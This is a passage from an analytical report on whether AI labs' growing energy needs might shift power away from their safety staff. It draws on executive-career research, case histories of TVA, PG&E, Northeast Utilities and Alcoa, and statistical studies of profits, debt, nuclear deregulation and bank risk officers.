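In Zorn's figures, the share of companies with a finance chief rose from 8% to just over 80% in about 22 years, an average of a little over three percentage points a year. At that pace, about one more company in ten would gain a finance chief in three years. A researcher who compared the companies at the start and end of those three years could easily miss a change that eventually reached most of them. So if energy executives have not yet risen far at the labs, that is weak evidence that they never will.

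Labs could change faster than the older companies did. The executives Warner and Abegglen surveyed in 1953 had spent an average of 24 years at their company, so people with a new skill rose slowly. By 2001, according to Cappelli and Hamori, top executives at the world's 100 largest companies reached their posts about four years sooner than in 1980 and had spent about five fewer years with their employer. AI labs are younger than these companies, and Anthropic has recruited experienced data-centre executives directly from larger companies. A lab can also create a new post without waiting for anyone to retire.

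The chief executive's job is different, particularly when a founder holds it. Stimpson found that companies hired outsiders to manage them through poor performance, after losses in the 1990s and mainly after low stock returns since 2000. A founder with strong voting rights can survive a bad year that would get a hired chief executive fired. If energy work is changing who has power at the labs, the change should therefore appear first one or two levels below the chief executive. Most of the older studies looked only at the top one or two posts, so they are of limited help there.

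### What happens to everyone else

None of these studies recorded what happened to safety staff. Fligstein studied presidents, Ocasio and Kim studied new chief executives, and Zorn studied finance chiefs, all of whom had reached the top. The chief operating officers in Zorn's data are the closest to a group that lost, but they were competing with finance chiefs to be the chief executive's deputy. A head of safety and a head of energy do different jobs and can both report to the chief executive.

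A company's top team may well have room for both energy and safety executives. *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, by Guadalupe, Li and Wulf, found that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive at large US companies has doubled since the mid-1980s. Most of the additional managers ran a single function, such as finance, law or marketing. New specialists therefore joined the top team without an equal number of others leaving.

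A larger team can still dilute the influence of its members. If a chief executive splits 12 hours of meetings a week equally among six direct reports, each gets two hours. If the number of reports doubles and the total stays the same, each gets one hour. The head of safety would lose half of that time, but an energy chief, as one of six newcomers, would account for only a small part of the loss.

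The best evidence that a leader's background affects people lower down comes from wages. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) compares US and Danish companies run by chief executives with and without business degrees. Within five years of appointing a chief executive with a business degree, US companies paid wages 6% lower than they otherwise would have, and the share of income going to workers fell by five percentage points. In Denmark, the declines were 3% and three points. The appointments did not make output, investment or employment grow faster.

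This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of careers. The companies were not already diverging before the appointment, and Acemoglu and colleagues also used cases in which the previous manager had retired or died. The results show that a change of leader can leave other people worse off even when the company grows no faster. But the people affected were ordinary workers, and a business degree is not the same as experience in energy, construction or finance. Wages are also not a measure of influence, since a lab could pay its safety researchers very well and still ignore them.

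Incentives may matter more than background, even in the wage results. *The End of Managerial Ideology* (Englander and Kaufman, 2004) argues that stock options in the 1990s turned US managers into a special class of shareholders, who then stopped believing they owed anything to workers and the public. Its case is historical and doesn't separate the effect of pay from other changes in that decade. If it is right, though, the background of a lab's executives could matter less than how much of their wealth depends on the lab's share price, and an executive trained in AI safety would face the same incentive as one who used to build power plants.

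## Case histories of safety staff in utilities and energy-hungry manufacturers

Unlike the studies of executives' careers, investigations of individual companies have sometimes recorded what happened to safety staff, usually after something went wrong. These investigations are relevant to the fourth step of the argument, that safety teams lose influence.

Three of the four companies below are US utilities that already owned their plants and pipelines when their troubles began. Their histories can show what happens to safety staff when a company faces a new bottleneck, but they show little about the effects of first taking over an energy supply. The fourth company, the aluminium maker Alcoa, did take over part of its energy supply, and worker safety later became its chief executive's top priority.

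### The Tennessee Valley Authority's safety reviewers

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is an electric utility owned by the US government. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, its board set up a Nuclear Safety Review Staff to check the work of the departments that designed, built and ran its reactors. The group was separate from those departments and advised the general manager and the board directly.

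The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, later questioned the group's director, Kermit Whitt. In the NRC's *Investigative Interview* (1986), Whitt explained that the reviewers sent their reports to the plant managers and asked for corrections, but could not order repairs. The reviewers decided for themselves which findings the board needed to see, and briefed it about once a quarter.

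By 1986 all of TVA's working reactors were shut down, and its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee still had no licence to operate. Dumaine (1986), in Fortune, put the cost of replacement electricity at $1 million a day. TVA could not run its reactors until it convinced the NRC that it could manage them safely.

At first this made the reviewers more important. In April 1985 an NRC official told Whitt that some TVA employees were afraid to report safety problems. TVA decided to have an outside contractor interview everyone who worked on Watts Bar and put the reviewers in charge of the contract. According to Whitt, most of TVA's managers believed the reviewers were the only group in the organization with any credibility with the NRC.

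Whitt had expected about 1,000 safety concerns but received nearly 2,000, and each took about 80 hours to investigate. At 1,800 working hours a year, the group's 22 technical people would have needed about four years to investigate them all, even if they did nothing else. The contractor took on many of the cases, and the group borrowed about 20 engineers from other departments. Even so, Whitt could keep only three or four people on ordinary safety reviews.

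As the group grew in 1985, it was losing the ability to choose its own work, months before anyone changed its reporting line. The same could happen to a lab's safety team if it hired 50 people to test new models and moved its researchers onto testing too.

The group was also divided. On December 19, 1985, one of its engineers, Bob Sauer, told a visiting NRC commissioner that Watts Bar was not meeting federal quality assurance rules. Whitt had not had time to read the presentation beforehand. He later said TVA had broken the rules many times, but that he would not have claimed it was breaking them continuously. On January 3, 1986, the NRC asked TVA for its official position.

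### How TVA restructured the group

Ten days later a retired admiral, Steven White, took charge of TVA's nuclear programme. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal bodies for Congress, examined the terms of his appointment. Its report, *TVA Nuclear Power* (1986), found that TVA was paying $355,200 a year for White's services, while eight private utilities paid an average of $138,040 to executives who seemed to have similar jobs. TVA's chairman earned $73,600. GAO concluded that the contract improperly avoided a legal limit on TVA salaries. TVA disputed this conclusion.

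White also brought in 25 managers on loan, mostly from engineering contractors. This fits the theory of strategic contingencies well, because TVA urgently needed people who could get reactors running, had few of its own, and gave the people it found money and authority.

The general manager moved the safety reviewers into White's department on January 17. White then renamed the group the Nuclear Manager's Review Group and appointed a new head. The auditors compared the old arrangement with the new one, which was still partly in draft in October.

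| | Before White's arrival | By October 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to | General manager and board | Manager of Nuclear Power (White) |
| Office | Knoxville, near the board | Chattanooga, near White |
| Professional posts | 35 | 28 planned |
| Topics for review | Chosen by the group | Approved in advance by White |
| Recommendations | Part of the group's normal work | Only when White asks for them |
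| Employees' safety concerns | Investigated by the group | Handled by a separate programme under White |

The smaller number of positions is the least informative of these changes, because the group no longer had to investigate employees' concerns. The rules on topics and recommendations matter much more, because a group that needs permission to examine a subject can't easily show that its manager is neglecting that subject.

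TVA's board defended the move as giving the reviewers a direct way to "force" corrective action. This argument was reasonable, because direct access to the board had let the reviewers report problems but hadn't made anyone act on them. A consultant had told White in March that the reviewers themselves thought neither top management nor the plants had done enough about their past recommendations.

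The drawback was that the board came to depend more on White for information. In its plan for reviving the nuclear programme, TVA said the board would learn about problems "first and primarily" through the head of nuclear power. The board would also hear from a new inspector general and from an industry body that inspected the programme once a year. Both were real checks, but neither gave the board its own resident team of nuclear engineers.

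Among its 26 managers on loan, TVA was paying up to $250,000 a year for a director of nuclear safety and licensing, one of the highest rates after White's, and $118,416 for the head of the review group, the lowest rate. The rates included the lenders' overheads and profits, so they are a poor measure of rank. Still, TVA was clearly willing to spend on safety work that helped it satisfy the regulator. It also retained ten part-time advisers for a separate safety review board. Safety specialists as a whole may well have gained resources, even though the independent reviewers lost their independence.

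### Did the restructuring silence the reviewers?

TVA's answer to the NRC about Watts Bar is the best test of the safety reviewers' influence. White's deputy asked the reviewers for their position within a day, and they worked through the night to write it. Three of them then spent more than a month documenting their case. On March 20 White told the NRC that TVA was, overall, complying with the rules. Whitt said White had asked him to read the reply and confirm that he had seen it, but had not asked for his agreement.

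White therefore heard the reviewers' case and decided against it. Whitt personally agreed with the letter and denied that any superior had pressed him to change his view. But White told NRC investigators that he had not focused on TVA's procedure for handling differing professional opinions at the time of the letter. The reviewers had lost their direct access to the board two months earlier, so they had no obvious way to appeal.

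Opinions on the letter remained divided. The Tennessean reported that a former senior NRC official had sworn that White's statement could not have misled a reasonable expert at the agency. Another said that any answer would have caused a dispute because the subject was so political.

The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (1986) noted that the agreement defining White's duties already ended the group's direct reporting to the board. The change was therefore part of the terms on which TVA hired White to solve its main problem. It could look like punishment for Sauer's presentation, because Whitt recalled that White first summoned him on January 17, the day of the transfer, and asked why his office was in Knoxville. The case is more relevant to AI labs if the change came from the hiring terms, since a safety group can then lose its independence without anyone wanting revenge.

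The subcommittee also pointed out that the reviewers had been describing many of TVA's problems since 1979, while the NRC's commissioners learned of them only in 1985. In a sworn statement, James O'Reilly, a former regional head of the NRC, defended the reviewers as a strength of TVA. He wanted the group to be large, experienced and independent, and to report directly to the board. But he also recalled that, before the restructuring, his own staff had grown more worried that TVA's management was not supporting the reviewers properly.

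Other evidence confirms that the earlier arrangement had serious faults. Stone (1987), in *Alleged Suppression of Information by TVA Nuclear Safety Review Staff*, examined eight complaints that the group's own managers had held back findings, mostly while it still reported to the board. Stone upheld none of them, but in one case the group's covering letter misleadingly implied that TVA had been right to dismiss two workers, when the report found one dismissal improper. In another, TVA's managers settled a dispute over missing safety calculations only after newspapers reported it.

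Publicity also had drawbacks. In 1984 the group wrote a highly critical report on an accident at TVA's Sequoyah plant, and its covering letter reached the press. Gerald Brantley, who led that investigation, afterwards let plant managers comment on his drafts so that disagreements would not appear in the newspapers. Whitt said he had begun to raise some points in person or by phone instead of in writing. The reviewers could still deliver criticism this way, but it left less of a record for anyone to check.

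Both groups examined how well TVA corrected known faults, which allows a rough comparison of the two arrangements. The original reviewers drafted a report that Stone thought significant because it exposed weaknesses in TVA's system for correcting faults. Their managers never issued it, saying that it needed a major rewrite, that TVA had since reorganized the departments concerned, and that nuclear management had promised a newer review within months. The renamed group did issue its report, in April 1987, as the NRC (1991) acknowledged in a letter to White. Reporting to White evidently didn't prevent the group from studying an awkward subject, though White had to approve it first.

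The auditors declined to judge whether the group had become less effective, saying that this would take more experience. By late September 1986, the group had finished two reviews and planned three more. There is therefore strong evidence that it lost formal independence but only weak evidence that TVA made worse safety decisions as a result.

### What followed at TVA

Sequoyah's reactors restarted in 1988, and the first reactor at Watts Bar started up in 1996. TVA had solved its immediate problem without a serious nuclear accident. This counts in favour of giving one experienced manager full authority, although TVA might have done just as well with independent reviewers.

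The pressure on staff also had causes that predated White. TVA later examined 775 complaints of intimidation, misconduct and similar problems at Watts Bar. Its inspector general was able to investigate 389 and found 72% of them invalid or unsupported. Investigators concluded that many employees believed there was a climate of intimidation, and that this belief discouraged people from reporting problems even though the climate itself could not be confirmed. They blamed unclear responsibilities, poor communication and a shortage of experienced managers, who were often preoccupied with schedules.

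Similar problems returned thirty years later. In *Request for Final Action* (2017), TVA's Office of the Inspector General concluded that managers at Watts Bar had put schedule ahead of safety in November 2015. People at the plant made 34 allegations to the NRC in 2016, more than at any other US nuclear site. Consultants who reviewed over 400 interviews found that staff did not trust management and that TVA's internal safety programmes had failed to recognize the warning signs. TVA's management accepted that managers had helped create a "chilled work environment" at the plant, one where people hesitate to raise safety concerns.

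The Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held Re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant* describes the NRC's response, a formal order that TVA agreed to after mediation in June 2017. Too much had changed since 1986 to blame White's restructuring. TVA's inspector general reported to the board and could investigate without the nuclear managers' permission. That independence helped the office discover that managers had misrepresented progress on a new reactor, but when it told the board in 2012, both the board and the managers resisted at first. The office still depended on the board's willingness to listen.

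The TVA case also complicates the theory of strategic contingencies. The scarce input was the regulator's approval, and in 1985 the reviewers had more credibility with the regulator than anyone else at TVA. On a simple reading of the theory, they should have gained lasting power. Instead, TVA hired outsiders who promised to win approval in another way, which made the reviewers easier to replace. A lab's safety team could lose influence in the same way under a law requiring safety approval.

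### Pacific Gas and Electric

In the early 2000s, the urgent problem for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California gas and electricity utility, was staying solvent. It filed for bankruptcy in 2001, during the state's electricity crisis, and emerged in 2004. In 2005, its former finance chief, Peter Darbee, became chief executive of the parent company. On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people.

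In June 2011, an independent panel appointed by the state regulator reported that many of PG&E's senior executives came from telecommunications, law and finance, and that too few understood how to run a gas network. The panel also criticized the company for having too many layers of management and focusing too much on financial results and its public image. Auditors for the regulator later found that PG&E had spent less on its gas pipelines than regulators had allowed for, while the business earned more than its authorized return.

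Pipeline engineers in such a company have to persuade executives who can't easily judge a technical warning themselves. The engineers' advice may carry less weight even if they keep their posts and reporting line, and an organization chart would not show the change. The panel's findings are consistent with this, but they describe the company after the accident and don't trace any particular decision to an executive's background.

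The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US pipeline accidents, traced the explosion to a badly welded section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The company's records wrongly described the section as seamless. Executives who arrived after the bankruptcy could not have caused the bad weld or the original error in the records. At most, their priorities help explain why PG&E's inspections still had not found the defect more than 50 years later.

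A weak regulator also contributed. The Los Angeles Times' *California PUC losing luster, clout* quotes the board's finding that the state's ineffective enforcement had "permitted PG&E's organizational failures to continue over many years". In 2012 the regulator reassigned some of its lawyers after they objected to a proposed settlement that included no fines for PG&E. A departing commissioner called the regulator "hopelessly out-gunned" by the companies it supervised.

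The disaster raised the standing of gas specialists. In 2011 PG&E separated its gas and electricity businesses and hired an experienced gas executive to run the gas business. The regulator imposed a $1.6 billion penalty in 2015, and a jury convicted the company of six crimes the next year. PG&E's history is some evidence that financial leadership can weaken engineers' influence, and stronger evidence that a disaster can restore it.

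### Northeast Utilities

Northeast Utilities, then the largest electricity company in New England, ran the three Millstone reactors in Connecticut. According to *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, by Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal, the company expected deregulation to bring competition from cheaper generators. Its nuclear plants were expensive to run, so it held down spending on them for several years.

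MacAvoy and Rosenthal attribute the trouble that followed to this strategy. Maintenance and engineering work fell behind, and the company accepted a growing risk that the regulator would close the plants. In their account, safety staff lost influence mainly through the budget. Even when engineers have every right to report a fault, it can go unfixed if the company hasn't paid for enough people to do the work.

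Reporting faults was difficult too. George Galatis, an engineer at Millstone, spent years objecting that the company was moving hot fuel into a storage pool in a way its licence did not allow. He eventually took the matter to the NRC, and in March 1996 Time magazine put the dispute on its cover. The NRC had been slow to act, so its performance became part of the scandal.

By the end of that month all three reactors were out of service, and the NRC would not let them restart without its approval. In October it ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to pay for independent oversight of the results. It fined the company $2.1 million in 1997. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never ran again.

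The long closure cost Northeast Utilities far more than the fine did. It also turned safety work from a low priority into a high one inside the company, because no reactor could earn money until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was satisfied with how managers treated people who raised concerns. The regulator had the power to keep the plants closed and was willing to use it. Few safety teams at AI labs can count on an outside body that could keep a model out of use in the same way.

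The case is more relevant to labs' spending commitments than to their ownership of energy supply. Competition pushed the company to cut costs, and an idle reactor still had to be staffed, guarded and paid for. A lab with long data centre contracts would face similar pressure to cut costs if prices for AI services fell, whether or not it owned its generators.

### Alcoa

Making aluminium takes so much electricity that the availability of cheap power largely determines where companies can build smelters. Alcoa began building its own hydroelectric dams in North Carolina and Tennessee in the 1910s. Of the four companies, it most resembles an AI lab that buys generators to remove a limit on its growth.

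Paul O'Neill became chief executive of the aluminum producer Alcoa in 1987. At his first meeting with investors, he announced that worker safety would be his priority. He required managers to report serious injuries to him quickly, along with a plan to prevent similar ones. In 1996 he dismissed a senior executive after a plant in Mexico failed to tell headquarters about workers who had fallen ill from fumes.

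According to the usual figures, injuries causing lost work time at Alcoa fell by almost 90%, from 1.86 per 100 workers a year in 1987 to about 0.2 in 2000. These figures count injuries, though popular accounts sometimes describe them as days lost. Alcoa was already much safer than most US employers when O'Neill arrived, with a rate roughly a third of the national average. It also bought other companies between 1987 and 2000, so the two figures describe different workforces.

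Alcoa shows that a company can own power plants and still make safety a leading priority. But O'Neill arrived about 70 years after Alcoa's first dams, so the case doesn't show whether moving into energy supply weakened the safety staff's influence at the time. Safety became a priority because O'Neill, as chief executive, cared about it and judged managers by it, not because the safety department was powerful. This supports the view that leaders' own preferences can outweigh a company's structure.

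Companies also find it easier to take worker safety seriously than the safety of their products or neighbours. An injury happens on site, to someone the managers know, and everyone can see the result within hours. O'Neill could also argue that studying a process carefully would make it both safer and more efficient. AI safety teams mostly deal with harm to people outside the company, some of which has never happened before, and they have no equivalent of an injury rate to report to the chief executive each day.

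Alcoa's record shows that a company can be famous for protecting its workers while giving less protection to the people living near its generators. In 1991 it pleaded guilty to hazardous-waste offences at its plant in Massena, New York. In 2003 it settled federal charges that it had overhauled its coal-burning power plant at Rockdale, Texas, without the required permits and pollution controls.

Boeing, which often comes up in discussions of finance and safety, is a weaker comparison because it outsourced more of its manufacturing instead of taking over the supply of a scarce input.

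### The problem with learning from disasters

PG&E and Northeast Utilities are well documented because an explosion and a forced closure led to official inquiries. The records on TVA exist largely because its reactors were shut down and its employees complained to Congress and the NRC. A utility that hired a powerful new nuclear chief, moved its safety reviewers and then ran its plants well would have left far fewer records.

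Studying only companies that had accidents can mislead, as this invented example shows. Suppose 100 companies face a new bottleneck and 20 of them weaken their safety staff. Five of those 20 later have a serious accident, as do four of the other 80. Someone who studies only the nine companies with accidents will find that five of them, or 56%, had weakened their safety staff, although only 20% of all the companies did. They will also miss the 15 companies that weakened their safety staff and had no accident.

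In this example, weakening the safety staff raises the risk of an accident from 5% to 25%, but a bottleneck leads to weaker safety staff in only one company in five. Accident inquiries can therefore make the fourth step of the argument look far more common than it is, even when they describe its consequences correctly.

Hindsight also distorts these case histories. After an explosion, investigators look for warnings that managers ignored, and a large company nearly always has some. They rarely count the similar warnings that turned out to be wrong, or check how often safer companies ignored similar warnings. A chief executive's background in finance also looks like a cause after an accident, though it would seem irrelevant at a company without one.

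Each company's trouble had causes besides its bottleneck. TVA had too few experienced managers, PG&E inherited a bad weld and faced a weak regulator, and Northeast Utilities was preparing for deregulation. The cases are most useful for showing how safety staff can lose influence, for example when the manager whose work they review also approves which topics they review. To estimate how often this happens, researchers need to choose companies before they know the outcome, as in some statistical studies of nuclear plants.

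## Statistical studies of financial pressure and of risk officers

Unlike accident inquiries, statistical studies can include companies where nothing went wrong. Studies of airlines, factories, nuclear plants and banks have counted accidents, injuries and losses. They didn't measure the influence of safety staff, so they are only indirect evidence on the fourth step of the argument. They help with two narrower questions: whether companies become less safe when money is tight, and whether a risk officer, an executive whose job is to limit the risks the rest of the company takes, changes what the company does.

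### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It tested whether an airline's operating margin, its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, predicted how many accidents it had the following year. Comparing profits and accidents in the same year would have been misleading, because an accident lowers profit in the year it happens.

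Rose's main estimate can be written as:

expected accidents = departures × exp(−0.969 × operating margin + other factors)

The other factors include the length of the airline's flights, its experience, its share of international flights and the year. One standard deviation in the operating margin was 7.6 percentage points, and an airline with a margin that much higher could expect about 7.4% fewer accidents (0.969 × 0.076 = 0.074). At the average rate for the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size.

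When Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, the estimated effect was larger and more precise. This supports the view that low profits cause accidents, rather than that good managers both make money and avoid accidents. Something else could still have changed at an airline in its low-profit years.

The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, with no clear effect among the largest. Rose suggested that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may leave them less freedom to cut back. If inspectors are the reason, financial pressure could matter more at AI labs, which have far fewer detailed safety standards to meet than airlines.

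Rose also looked at incidents, dangerous events that stopped short of an accident. For small airlines, an extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, but the largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. These results are hard to interpret because a careful airline may report more of its incidents. AI labs' disclosures have the same problem, since a lab that discloses more incidents than its rivals may be more dangerous or just more honest.

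A later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, as summarized by Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Madsen therefore disagrees with Rose about airlines that are doing unusually badly.

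Research on workplace injuries found a similar pattern. According to the public health blog The Pump Handle, Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found higher injury rates at companies that barely met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that beat them comfortably or missed them completely. A likely explanation is that managers cut back on safety when a small saving will get them to their target. Managers far below the target can't reach it that way, and those far above it don't need to.

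If this applies to AI labs, a publicly traded lab would put the most pressure on its safety team in quarters when its results are close to the forecast. Outsiders could check whether testing periods are shorter in those quarters, though a few quarters of data from one or two labs would be weak evidence.

### Debt and workplace injuries

The largest of these studies, Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), matched government injury records from 25,380 US workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. It left out financial companies and regulated utilities.

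Cohn and Wardlaw expected safety to suffer when companies were short of money, because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to quantify. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, Wardlaw said that companies with cash-flow trouble often pay their lenders at the expense of less definite claims such as safety. The value of much of an AI safety team's work, such as alignment research, is also hard to quantify.

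They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's ratio of debt to assets, about 22 percentage points, was associated with a 5.6% higher injury rate the next year. For injuries serious enough to cost a day's work, the increase was 6.5%. At an average workplace, the rate would rise from about 4.1 injuries per 100 workers to 4.4. This change is small, but larger than earlier estimates of the effect of safety inspections that end in fines.

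These comparisons followed the same workplaces over time and accounted for changes in each industry and state. Debt in one year predicted injuries in the next, but injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it less likely that the cost of injuries led companies to borrow. Even so, Cohn and Wardlaw warned against treating this result as strong evidence of cause and effect.

For better evidence, they looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

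- In 2004, Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit dried up, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- Between 2002 and 2009, large swings in the oil price changed the cash available to companies that produced oil, including for their factories in other industries.

In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared the change in injuries at affected workplaces with the change at similar, unaffected workplaces. Injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. A change of one standard deviation in cash flow corresponded to a change of between 8.4% and 11.9% in injuries.

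The scaling makes the effects look larger than the ones the events produced. The tax holiday gave the average affected company extra cash equal to only about 28% of a standard deviation, and the estimated fall in injuries was about 2.4%. The tax holiday is also the cleanest of the three tests. The workplaces in the credit-crisis comparison were already following different trends before the crisis, and the oil comparison depends on 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. But when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, the tax holiday's effect was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models. The main evidence for a causal effect is therefore that three unrelated events gave results in the same direction.

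An older study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw replied that the study had a small sample and counted violations found by inspectors, and that a company short of money can make work more dangerous without breaking a rule. Similarly, a lab could keep every promise in its safety policy while giving its testers less time.

Newer studies suggest that the effect of financial pressure on safety depends on who applies it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examined companies that had broken a condition of a loan, which gives lenders a say in how the company is run. It found that the lenders' pressure to cut costs made workplaces less safe. However, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates fell after private equity buyouts, although such deals usually add debt. They attributed the fall to the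 new owners freeing managers from the pressure to report good results every quarter.

There is fairly good evidence that financial pressure can make a company less safe, but it applies equally to labs that only rent their computing power. Cohn and Wardlaw counted only ordinary debt, so applying their result to labs requires assuming that long contracts for computing power and electricity put similar pressure on managers.

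### Reactors that lose money when they stop

Profit pressure can also improve safety if an unsafe plant earns nothing. Starting in the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices based on their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

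Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with the difference-in-differences method. In an invented example, unsafe events fell from 10 to 6 a year at the reactors that utilities sold, and from 10 to 8 at the reactors they kept. The method would attribute only the difference between the two drops, two events a year, to the sales. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

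Hausman found that unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the reactors with new owners. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that electricity generation at these reactors rose by 10 percentage points, which could have created more opportunities for accidents.

Hausman's explanation is that a nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of profit whenever the plant stops. Suppose a one-gigawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs. It makes $720,000 a day, so a 30-day shutdown costs $21.6 million. If $4 million of extra maintenance cuts the chance of such a shutdown from 40% to 10%, it saves about $6.5 million on average, and the owner should pay for it even if it doesn't care about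 safety. A utility whose regulator lets it recover its costs has less reason to pay for the maintenance.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the analysis after correcting what they regarded as problems with the data and method. They found that the sales had a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, a main measure of reactor safety, and that the effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The claim that safety improved is disputed, but Lei and Tsai did not find that it got worse.

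The American result may also not apply elsewhere. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended Davis and Wolfram's work to reactors around the world and found that the effect of market reforms on reliability varied widely by country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. The study examined reliability, not safety, but it is relevant because Hausman's explanation depends on owners wanting to keep their plants running.

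It also depends on a regulator that can keep an unsafe plant closed, as the NRC did at Northeast Utilities. Hausman added that an owner might skip repairs at a plant that was about to close, and that owners have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe because their liability for one is limited.

At an AI lab, safety work before a release often costs revenue instead of protecting it. Once a model is in use, safety work is more likely to protect revenue. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a failure that forced it to withdraw all its models for a week could cost it about $1.3 billion.

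A lab in that position has a strong reason to listen to staff who can prevent a forced withdrawal. That might help staff who work on security and monitoring more than those who study dangers that would not interrupt sales.

### Measuring a risk officer's standing

Banks offer the best comparison for the effect of giving a risk specialist more authority. A bank's chief risk officer, like a lab's head of safety, has to restrain colleagues who bring in money.

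Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They used annual reports and other filings going back to 1994 to build an index from six facts about each company. The figures below are averages over all companies and years, and the last column lists what an outsider could look for at a lab.

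| Part of the index | Figure for banks | Possible equivalent at a lab |
|---|---:|---|
| Has a chief risk officer | 80.6% | Has a head of safety |
| The officer has executive rank | 40.2% | The head of safety has executive rank |
| The officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% | The same, if the lab publishes executives' pay |
| The officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 31.3% | Pay compared with the heads of research and energy |
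| An independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% | An independent director on the safety committee knows AI safety |
| The risk committee meets more often than average | 43.9% | The board discusses safety more often than at other labs |

Ellul and Yerramilli then combined the six facts into a single score using a statistical technique called principal component analysis. It finds the weights that best capture what the facts have in common, so the researchers didn't have to decide how much each should count.

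The main measure of risk was a company's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which is 12 or 13 days. This fall averaged 4.7%. In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, a company with an index score one standard deviation higher had a 10.6% smaller fall, fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the fall was 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on the method. A 13.2% reduction would bring an average fall of 4.7% down to about 4.1%.

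The upper figure comes from comparing each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between cautious and aggressive banks can't explain it. But a bank that became more cautious after a bad year could both cut its risks and promote its risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result. They also thought that the risk officer's influence and the bank's attitude to risk both mattered in practice and were very hard to separate. The study is therefore good evidence of a correlation but only suggestive evidence of a cause.

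Some of their other findings suggest that a bank's general attitude to risk mattered a lot. The banks that lost most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management afterwards any more than other banks did. Banks with longer-serving chief executives also tended to have weaker risk functions. This is a reason to ask whether the safety team's standing at founder-controlled labs reflects anything more than the founders' attitude.

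Banks with higher scores on the index seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the very large holdings of the biggest banks. The index also had no clear relationship with derivatives trading during the crisis.

### When risk officers favour risk

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower repays a loan. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) asked why banks bought so many of the newest and least tested kinds of derivatives after appointing people to control risk.

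A study covered the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto's summary, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives, such as swaps and credit derivatives, but not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. If these banks had simply been expanding their trading, they would probably have used more of both kinds.

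JPMorgan's holdings of credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, the year it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. But the use of these contracts was spreading quickly at the time, so the increase at one bank is poor evidence of the officer's effect. Banks also chose when to appoint risk officers, and some may have appointed them because they already planned to take more risk. The study's main result is therefore a correlation, though the explanation for it is plausible.

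Part of that explanation concerns the motives of risk specialists, who had gained influence during the financial troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few banks feared failure. Pernell told Newswise that they "rebranded themselves" to show that they were still useful. They stopped promising mainly to reduce risk and promised to earn as much as possible for the risk the bank was allowed to take, using derivatives to bring the bank right up to that limit.

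New laws after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s then encouraged banks to promote these specialists, to show regulators that the banks took risk seriously. The promotions gave authority to people who favoured derivatives. Finance chiefs had changed in much the same way as they rose, and a lab's safety team could change that way too.

The other part of the explanation is moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. Once a bank had appointed a risk officer, its other managers may have assumed that someone else was managing risk and stopped restraining themselves.

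This could make a company less safe even if the new officer is competent. Suppose engineers at a lab normally catch 50 of every 100 serious faults. After the lab sets up a safety office, the engineers become less careful and catch only 20, and the office catches another 20. The lab then releases 60 faults instead of 50. It is uncertain whether bank managers reasoned this way, because the study inferred their reasoning from the banks' holdings.

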